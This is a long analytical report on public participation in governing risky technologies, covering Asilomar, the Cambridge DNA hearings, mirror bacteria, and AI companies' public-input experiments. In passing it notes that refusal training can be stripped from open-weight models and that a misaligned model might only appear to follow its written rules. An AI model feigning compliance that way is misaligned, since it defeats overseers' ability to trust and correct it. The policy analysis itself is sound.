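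The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. They invited people who were doing recombinant DNA research or planning to, experts on the possible hazards, and others whom the session chairmen chose. These criteria did not provide for laboratory technicians, people living near the laboratories or other members of the public. Science for the People, a movement of radical scientists, sent an open letter instead of attending. It accused molecular biologists of usurping the decision and called for the public to take part directly.

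The Asilomar programme included a session on ethical and legal questions, but the conclusions dealt almost entirely with keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Lewis (2009) thinks Asilomar succeeded because the organizers concentrated on the one problem that blocked further research and that science could in principle solve, namely which precautions would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But science can't determine what level is acceptable, and at Asilomar the people who wanted to do the experiments made that judgement for everyone else.

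Researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, writing in The Conversation in 2023, argue that wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda. They suggest it might even have prevented the high prices of recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease. That is a lot to expect of a meeting held almost half a century earlier, since those prices also depend on later decisions about patents and health insurance. They are more convincing when they argue that scientists eager to return to work are unlikely to spend much time asking who will be able to afford the results.

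The organizers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed with suitable precautions. The general moratorium had lasted about seven months.

The main rule was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set out four levels:

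| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism that is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | Might create an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
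| High | Could cause severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the most important idea, because an accident is much less likely to start an epidemic if the strain cannot survive outside the laboratory. The participants expected such strains to make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They also postponed some experiments, including those using toxin genes or genes from highly dangerous germs, and large-scale work on potentially harmful products. The rules were to be strictest at first and change as people learned more, which is close to what Collingridge recommended for technologies with unknown effects.

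The Asilomar conference did not settle how to enforce the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of American medical research, then wrote guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by the strength of their physical containment. The NIH could require the researchers it funded to follow the guidelines, but it was not a regulator and had little power over private companies.

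### The Cambridge hearings

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether recombinant DNA research should take place there at all. Cambridge is home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, a local newspaper had run a cover story on the plan two weeks earlier, headlined "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, seized on the story and called the hearing.

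Residents filled City Hall, and some picketed outside with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In a recording of the hearings, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room, including himself, are laypeople. When some people asked whether the danger was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, which did little to reassure the audience (Cambridge Day, 2026). Both sides included Nobel laureates. Councillor Saundra Graham concluded that scientists must be deeply divided if they needed politicians "known to make crazy decisions" to settle the matter.

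At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories. It also decided to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and then by another 30 days.

Opponents of the research were dissatisfied too. In *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter of Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers for both sides. The group also objected that the moratorium did not cover experiments in P1 and P2 laboratories. The NIH considered these experiments less dangerous, but nobody had measured the risks, and any mistake would matter more in a laboratory with few physical barriers. Both complaints were reasonable, though the group was hardly neutral and wanted a much broader national moratorium.

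### The citizens' board

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. As Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, he rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would become a "debating society". He also rejected a panel of scientists because it would be hard to find any who understood the subject but had no fixed opinion on it.

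He appointed the city's health commissioner and eight other residents:

- a former mayor who was now a businessman
- a former city councillor
- a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital
- a structural engineer
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a university specialist in urban and environmental policy
- a member of a neighbourhood committee

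None of the board's members did biological research, but several had medical training or political experience. They were less typical of the city than people chosen by lot would have been, and the method relied on Sullivan to choose fairly. Later reports differ on whether the board had seven or eight members. The city had an acting health commissioner by January 1977, which may explain part of the difference.

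The board met twice a week for about four months. It worked like a jury, hearing 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberating for another 25. Phillip Sharp, a biologist at MIT, invited the members there and explained what the scientists planned to do. Meanwhile, researchers campaigned for public support by speaking in churches, running information stands and showing council representatives around their laboratories.

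The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. Its most important addition required every experiment in a P3 laboratory to use bacteria of at least level EK2, meaning a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes the chairman, Daniel Hayes, as saying this would add caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board feared that the NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories.

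The board's rule is weak evidence that lay people notice what experts miss, because the board borrowed it from a study at the University of Michigan. Its members did, however, understand a technical dispute well enough to choose between proposals. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised them for educating themselves and for their "sober judgement", even though the board had decided against him. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the EK2 rule was stricter than necessary.

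The existing data favoured the supporters of the research, according to Cambridge Day, although they also had the more polished case, which may have swayed the board. Later research showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonize a healthy human gut, and no known public health crisis has come from recombinant DNA. But bioterrorism was a serious gap in the debate. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people completely ignored it and that almost all the discussion concerned accidental release.

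### What the city enacted

The board could only recommend, so the elected council made the final decision. On 7 February 1977, it rejected a complete ban proposed by Vellucci and then adopted the board's rules by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted in favour, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including people without federal funding. It also added several requirements:

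- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff and test its bacteria for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community representative from outside the institution.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria survived in their workers' bodies, and investigate unusual illnesses.
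- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposed experiment and inspect laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of 200 dollars a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The ordinance banned any experiment that needed more protection than a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. If the NIH relaxed its requirements for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the lower level of protection.

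The seven-month moratorium had little effect on Harvard because the university's new laboratory would not be ready until May or June. It affected MIT more, since MIT already had some P3 laboratories. A city could also control only what happened within its borders. The councillor Barbara Ackerman, who had guided the rules through the council, said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

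### Did the rules help the industry?

Observer (2026) claims that clear rules made Cambridge the obvious home for the biotechnology industry, and presents this as a lesson for AI. The industry is certainly there, with 130 biotechnology companies now holding permits for biological research in the city, according to Cambridge Day.

In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the historian Robin Scheffler argues that local regulation around Boston helped commercial biotechnology to operate. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* attributes this partly to the certainty that the rules gave companies. A company that knows which permits it needs has less reason to fear that angry residents will close it down a year later. Lenders and property developers also needed some assurance before they paid for expensive laboratories.

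The history of Biogen, one of the first companies to come, only partly supports this explanation. In 1981, the council passed an ordinance aimed at private manufacturers, which also made them share the cost of enforcement. But Biogen had announced the previous autumn that it planned to move to East Cambridge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, so the new rules cannot explain its original choice. The company did know about the 1977 ordinance, and it stayed when the city added more requirements.

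Biogen had another reason to choose Cambridge, since one of its founders, Phillip Sharp, worked at MIT. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) points to the attraction of nearby universities and to the property developers who built laboratories in the city. The people who praise the rules most warmly include Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee that enforces them, and Robert Neer, who chaired it in 1981. Both know the system well but have an interest in its reputation.

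Eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research. A proper test would compare the growth of biotechnology in those places with that in similar places without such laws. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that strict rules didn't drive the industry out of Cambridge, and suggests that they helped. The universities are a more likely reason companies wanted to be there in the first place. AI developers are less tied to one city, since they can train a model in a distant data centre.

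Even Vellucci came to accept the industry. He had cast the only vote against the 1981 ordinance because he did not want such work in a city of 100,000 people. But when Biogen's laboratory opened, he reportedly said he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes" (*From Controversy to Cure*).

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, almost 50 years after Asilomar, 38 scientists, including Church, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Their call for restraint came much earlier in the technology's development than the one at Asilomar.

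Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

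Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because living things often recognize each other by the shape of their molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues conclude that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The authors cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

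If they are right, mirror bacteria come closer to Bostrom's definition of a black ball than anything recombinant DNA has produced. At first the danger resembled his Type-0, since public funders supported the work without recognizing the threat. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells, as Ireland (2026) describes in *Danger in the mirror*. Chinese and European funders supported related research. Yet scientists had already published a warning about mirror life in *Science* in 1992. The danger is now widely known, but someone could still make such an organism carelessly or on purpose.

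The warning is more credible because several of the authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were initially sceptical that there was a major risk. A 300-page technical report accompanied the article. But much of the argument relies on extrapolation from existing bacteria and from experiments with individual mirror molecules. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse call the risks uncertain and say it would be best not to find out.

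### What the scientists recommended

Adamala and colleagues argue that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommend that authorities forbid research aimed at creating one, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments consider passing further laws and monitoring certain materials. They would not restrict most related research, including work on individual mirror molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting medicines.

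Asilomar's main solution would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, much as they made the EK2 strain too weak to live outside the laboratory. But the bacteria might evolve to live without the substance or escape through human error, and once such an organism existed, someone could remove its safeguards. A drug that killed mirror bacteria would also be of limited use, because nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

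Society loses little by waiting, because mirror bacteria have few expected benefits and scientists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Even if the chance that mirror bacteria would kill everyone were only one in a million, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, with almost no benefit to weigh against them.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

The scientists planned a series of meetings for 2025, including events in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, to examine their findings and discuss precautions (*Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024)). Ireland reports that the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings or talks. As of February 2026, the next large event was due in Singapore that autumn.

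The resulting statements vary in strength. In 2025, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar produced an appeal not to create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror life. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

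None of this was a binding international ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. Even so, the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Voluntary restraint seems to be working so far, but few people have had a strong reason to abandon it.

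### Where scientists disagree

Most of the public disagreement is about how strong the evidence is and which related research to restrict. Few scientists, if any, openly argue for creating mirror bacteria. Some researchers doubt that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system as well as the warning suggests. They point out that certain sugars that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already occur in different mirror forms across species. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

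Fady wants laboratories to test this, which they can do with individual molecules without building a mirror bacterium. The results could strengthen or weaken the warning. Physicists working on the atomic bomb, by contrast, had to rely on calculations until the first test.

Scientists also disagree about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. It could simplify the manufacture of some medicines, but would be a major step towards mirror life. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, but he could accept its use outside cells if scientists promised never to take the next step towards mirror life. Many people in biomedicine and biotechnology fear that broad restrictions would block valuable work.

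Others think it is too early for new rules and expect scientists to regulate themselves. Sana Zakaria, who studies emerging technology at the research institute RAND Europe, asks what signs they would take to mean that the time for rules had come, and who would be responsible for noticing them. Her colleagues have tested existing oversight against imagined futures, including one in which political tension leads a state to develop a new biological weapon. Many experts who at first trusted self-regulation changed their minds after considering such scenarios.

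### How AI compares

Both groups of biologists acted before a large industry depended on the technology. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. The same debate about AI is taking place after companies have released products and invested heavily in the next ones.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1977 | Mirror bacteria, 2024–2026 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
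| Cost of holding back | Months of delay to promising research | Small | Potentially very large |
| Who could proceed | Many university laboratories | Nobody yet, probably for at least a decade | A few companies, then others within months |
| Commercial pressure | Weak at first, strong by 1980 | Weak | Very strong |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Uncertain at the time | Probably not after release into the wild | Only while the developer controls the model |

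The most important difference is the number of lives that could be lost by waiting. Suppose, very optimistically, that a superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom mentions. A one-year pause would then have to reduce the chance of killing all 8 billion people by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. This calculation counts only people alive today, and the required reduction would be smaller if the technology saved fewer lives. For mirror bacteria, a reduction of one in a million would be enough to justify waiting.

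There is also less time to debate halting AI development than mirror-bacteria research. A mirror bacterium would require large investments and major technical advances, so funders can stop most projects by refusing to pay. Frontier AI developers can raise money from investors and customers, and they fear being overtaken by rivals only months behind. Anthropic has said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. The biologists of 1974 had an easier task because they asked everyone to stop the same experiments at once and no company stood to lose a market.

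AI can resemble either case, depending on whether a model can be withdrawn. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, much as Cambridge could tighten its rules or close a laboratory. An open-weight model is more like a mirror bacterium, since nobody can recall every copy. If the comparison holds, the public would need to decide about a dangerous open-weight model before its release, and perhaps before its training, because someone could steal the trained model.

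## Public consultations run by AI companies

AI companies have asked members of the public for advice, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. The companies decided what to do with the answers, whereas elected councillors turned the Cambridge review board's advice into law. In the three best-known attempts, in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI paid outside teams to run consultations, Anthropic trained a model on rules that Americans had suggested, and Meta organized discussions in five countries. Models have become far more capable since then, so these experiments are better evidence about methods than about what people want now.

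### OpenAI's grants and Recursive Public

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten grants of 100,000 dollars each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It suggested eight questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and how it should discuss the views of public figures. Teams could also write their own questions, and each team had to involve at least 500 people. The results would not bind OpenAI, at least at first, and the company cared more about finding better methods than about the specific answers.

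Chatham House, a British think tank, ran one of the ten projects with the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, and vTaiwan, a civic group whose online discussions have influenced Taiwanese legislation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) takes its name from feeding the results of one discussion into the next. The team first asked what the priorities for governing AI should be. It then asked whether a chatbot's answers on subjects like women's rights should depend on the local culture or law, a more divisive question from OpenAI's list.

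The team had no money for recruitment and relied on social media, newsletters and its own contacts. It counted 528 people in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan, although it puts participation in the online discussions at only "700+". In the international group, about 65 per cent were men, and 52 per cent worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend such samples because vTaiwan tries to hear from every interested group rather than mirror the population. That makes sense for a dispute about Uber, where the organizers can invite drivers, passengers and officials, but it is less suitable for a possible black ball, which would affect everybody.

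Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that all the groups support. Researchers and language models then summarized the results. Only the Taiwanese participants also had an in-person meeting, which about 40 people attended.

| Discussion | Statements | At least 70% agreement |
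|---|---|---|
| Priorities for governing AI, international group | 389 | 307 (79%) |
| Culture and human rights, youth group | 51 | 2 (4%) |
| Culture and human rights, Taiwan | 75 | 43 (57%) |

People agreed easily on broad aims such as transparency, but they agreed much less on what to do when two values conflict. The young participants voted 144 to 106 that chatbots in very religious countries should reflect local traditions, but 195 to 74 against chatbots following a country's laws where those laws disregard human rights. The Taiwanese participants may have agreed more often because they lived in one country, though they also voted on different statements.

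In the open discussion, participants raised issues missing from OpenAI's list. They largely agreed that countries should prevent an AI arms race and that the world needs a permanent forum on AI regulation. But they largely rejected a world government or a single global agency to supervise AI, which is close to the kind of authority Bostrom considers.

The results went to OpenAI, but the project had no equivalent of the Taiwanese parliament, which can act on vTaiwan's conclusions. Devine and colleagues admitted this and recommended connecting future discussions to real decisions.

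### What became of OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into the company's models and reported what the ten funded teams had learned. Some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. This is a reason to ask people again after setting a rule that the company can revise, and to ask them several times before making an irreversible decision.

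OpenAI's new team published its main results in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 sensitive prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document describing how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI had trained that model on data about human preferences, which may have raised the agreement.

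OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the document. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Participants also judged each answer separately, without discussing it with others or considering wider effects such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges these limits.

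OpenAI's programme continued, but as a survey rather than a deliberation. The company says it is still investing in collective alignment. In August 2026, Landemore, who had advised the original grant programme, wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

### From public statements to training rules

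Anthropic's experiment went further because the company trained a model on the results. Its usual method, Constitutional AI, starts with a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers by how well they follow these principles, and the better ones are made more likely. Anthropic normally writes the constitution itself, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to create one based on public input.

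Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot that included such people had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out some of the indirect stakeholders Cooper wanted to include, who are affected by AI without using it.

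The participants also used Polis, where they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements into a constitution in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible, which left 275. One they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of doing so.
2. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
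3. The researchers scored each statement by its support in both groups and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score in the third step, called group-aware consensus, is the product of the two groups' levels of agreement:

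GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The lowest score to qualify was 0.723. If both groups support a statement equally, about 85 per cent of each must agree for it to reach that score. A statement that 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other support scores 0.38, so it fails even if the first group is much larger.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula gives each of the two groups some power to block a rule, but it offers little protection to a minority spread across both. If 12 per cent of each group object strongly to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.77 and passes. The cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary, since it depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution.

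### How the public's model compared

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The two models were almost equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of language and general knowledge, against 72.4 for the standard model, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 85.2. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, disability and religion. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

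Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. The standard model scored 22 points higher on a second scale, but Huang and colleagues call that scale harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The gap is small either way, since the higher-scoring model would win only about 53 per cent of comparisons.

The public's model reflected American political opinions less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. This was probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

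These results show that a company can use the public's rules without making a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that those rules are better, since the researchers compared only one model of each kind and did not directly measure how closely either followed its constitution.

### What Anthropic kept

Sources disagree about how much of the public's constitution Anthropic used in a released model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) says that the version of Claude released in March 2024 was "based on the constitution we created". *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic trained a released model on only one of the public's clauses, which encouraged respect for disability rights. The second account is more credible because Anthropic described the clause as an addition to its existing constitution.

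Anthropic has continued to ask people about AI, but it did not involve the public in writing Claude's latest rules. According to Landemore, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week in 2025 about how they used AI and what they hoped for. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which it says "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A small internal team wrote it with advice from some outside experts and Claude, but without a public consultation like the one in 2023.

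### Meta's Community Forum

Meta's forum involved much more discussion than the other two experiments. Meta had worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on earlier forums, including one in 2022 on bullying in virtual reality and one in 2023 on generative AI. The third, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Participants discussed how agents should interact with people, and how far agents should personalize their help or act without being asked.

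The lab belongs to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with separate discussions for each country. Participants read background material on the benefits and drawbacks of 19 proposals, then alternated between small groups and larger sessions where experts answered their questions. A control group of about 1,000 other people filled in the same surveys before and after but did not deliberate. This lets researchers separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway.

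Participants generally welcomed AI agents but wanted to stay in control of them. They preferred to choose whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, rather than have this switched on by default. They wanted agents to ask questions when a request was unclear and to say what they had done. They were more willing to accept an agent's help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it.

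After the discussions, fewer participants believed that AI would make people less lonely, and more believed that agents helped people to be creative. Participants understood some facts about AI better, but still struggled with technical matters such as why models make things up. In several countries, they became much more positive about AI's benefits. In Turkey, the share who used AI rose from nearly 70 per cent to 84 per cent, but CDDRL gives no figure for the control group, whose use may have risen too.

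Greater enthusiasm may simply reflect better information. But it also suits a company that sells AI products, so a forum on whether to build a dangerous system would need organizers and experts independent of the system's developer.

CDDRL does not report what Meta did with the recommendations. Landemore mentions no later forum on AI and urges Meta to replace its "one-off pilots" with a permanent institution.

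### How much power did the companies give up?

Ovadya and colleagues propose comparing such projects on a scale of "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The scale measures how much power over a particular decision has passed from a company, government or other authority to a democratic process.

| Level | How the decision is made |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone. |
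| L1 | The authority asks for advice when it likes, and interprets the advice as it sees fit. |
| L2 | The public process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. |
| L3 | The public's decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within its remit. |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when an agreed condition is met. |
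| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1, because the public's statements informed Anthropic but did not bind it. The experiment would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for rewriting, accepting or rejecting the statements, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. Ovadya and colleagues also place Meta's forums at L1. They do not grade OpenAI's grants, but these fit L1 at most, since OpenAI had said the results would not be binding. OpenAI's 2025 survey is a clearer case of L1, because it led to changes in the Model Spec.

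A high level is not always better, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to a process whose participants are unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate. They therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the public's trust and the authority's ability to keep its promise. Recursive Public would have been a poor candidate for L3 because half of its international group worked with AI. Meta's forum seems better suited to L3 because participants had balanced material and time to discuss it.

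The level also doesn't measure how important the decision is. A company could let the public make binding rules about a chatbot's tone and still decide alone whether to build a superintelligence. For a possible black ball, L4 would be the most useful, because it could work like the early-warning signs that Cremer and Whittlestone propose. A company could promise that if a model passed a certain test, a citizens' panel would decide whether to release it.

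### Asking how, but not whether

The main criticism of all three experiments is that they asked how a model should behave, not whether or when anyone should build it. Just before OpenAI launched its grants, its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But none of the eight questions OpenAI then suggested to the teams concerned deployment.

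Rules about behaviour can reduce some of the danger, for instance by making a model refuse to help with weapons. But users can remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse, and a written rule would not protect anyone from a misaligned model that only appeared to follow it.

OpenAI justified the limit by saying it could train one model with the public's recommendations and another without them, then compare the two. Nobody can run that kind of test on the decision to build superintelligence. The company also described the grants as a first step that would complement government regulation, not replace it. These were fair reasons for a pilot in 2023, but they are less convincing now that the company has had three years to put a harder question to the public.

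The organizers mostly agree that public input should go further. The Collective Intelligence Project calls training a model on public rules "a promising initial strategy". It also wants the public involved before a model's release, and suggests experimenting with how AI companies are governed. In a separate 2023 project, it worked with OpenAI to rank the language model risks that most worried Americans. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for making a decision democratically is strongest when the decision seriously affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid its effects. One of their examples is the safety standards a model must meet before release.

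Critics of company-run consultations may prefer to leave such decisions to governments. Ovadya and colleagues answer that governments are necessary but slow, that some are undemocratic, and that companies know more about their own systems. They also respond to the fear that consultation would slow AI down, arguing that better methods could make consultation faster. Neither answer fully addresses competition between companies, since a vote at one company would not bind its rivals.

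More recent statements from OpenAI sound more ambitious. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that in April 2026 the company's chief executive called for decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes rather than by AI companies alone. The article questions how this could work while AI companies spend millions on political lobbying. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI now proposes audits, incident reporting and public input after opposing a California bill with similar safeguards. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules, rather than to the bill's aims.

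In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that work on smarter AI should continue. Someone would have to set those limits, and a survey about chatbot answers is not a suitable way to do so.

Landemore suggests that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. She expects this to produce a first draft of a global constitution for AI within months. People would then revise the draft in live online discussions and citizens' assemblies. She concedes that chatbot users are not representative of humanity and that models may distort people's answers when summarizing them. The companies would also collect and summarize opinions about their own regulation, so outsiders would need access to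 the original answers.

### A council to choose constitutions

A June 2026 proposal, described in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would take some of the choice of constitution away from AI companies. A "People's AI Constitution Council" would choose three constitutions, and the US federal government could buy a model only if its developer had trained it on one of them. The council would have 100 members, chosen by lot to represent the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training.

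The council would select constitutions rather than write them. Frontier developers and a few research organizations could submit candidates, as could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test how models trained on each candidate behaved and warn the council of risks. If AI advanced so far that a chosen constitution was no longer adequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments. Otherwise the constitution would stand for two years, after which the next council could keep, amend or replace it.

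This arrangement would give the public more power than any of the three experiments did. On the Democracy Levels scale, it would be roughly L3 for government purchases, because the council's choice would be binding. The regular two-year cycle would bring it closer to L4. Companies could still sell models trained on other constitutions if they gave up the federal contracts that required an approved one. Frazier expects few to do so and thinks other large customers would also come to prefer the approved models.

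The practical effect might still be small. If the council chose constitutions that three leading developers had already written, those developers would not have to change anything. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the training material, which could influence what members saw as realistic or dangerous. The requirement for 100,000 signatures would favour well-organized groups over individual citizens.

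The council could choose a constitution with strict rules on biological weapons, and CAISI could test whether models obeyed them. But the council would have no power to stop a company from training a more dangerous model, to delay that model's release to private customers, or to prevent anyone from publishing its parameters. Companies would still make those decisions unless a legislature took that power from them.

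## What elected legislatures have decided: the United States, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, no American legislature had decided whether anyone may build a superintelligence. Congress had debated AI for more than three years without passing a general law on the safety of the most powerful models. Several states had passed laws, mostly requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. In 2024, California's legislature passed the bill that came closest to making safety a condition for training a model, but the governor vetoed it.

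### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, wanted to pass a bipartisan AI law within a year, according to the Associated Press article *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*. He began with nine "AI Insight Forums", at which technology executives, researchers and others advised senators. The public and the press could not attend, and the Senate has released no comprehensive record of the discussions.

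Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that they asked Schumer that June to hold public hearings instead. They also asked him to hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems. They object that executives had extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess the executives' claims.

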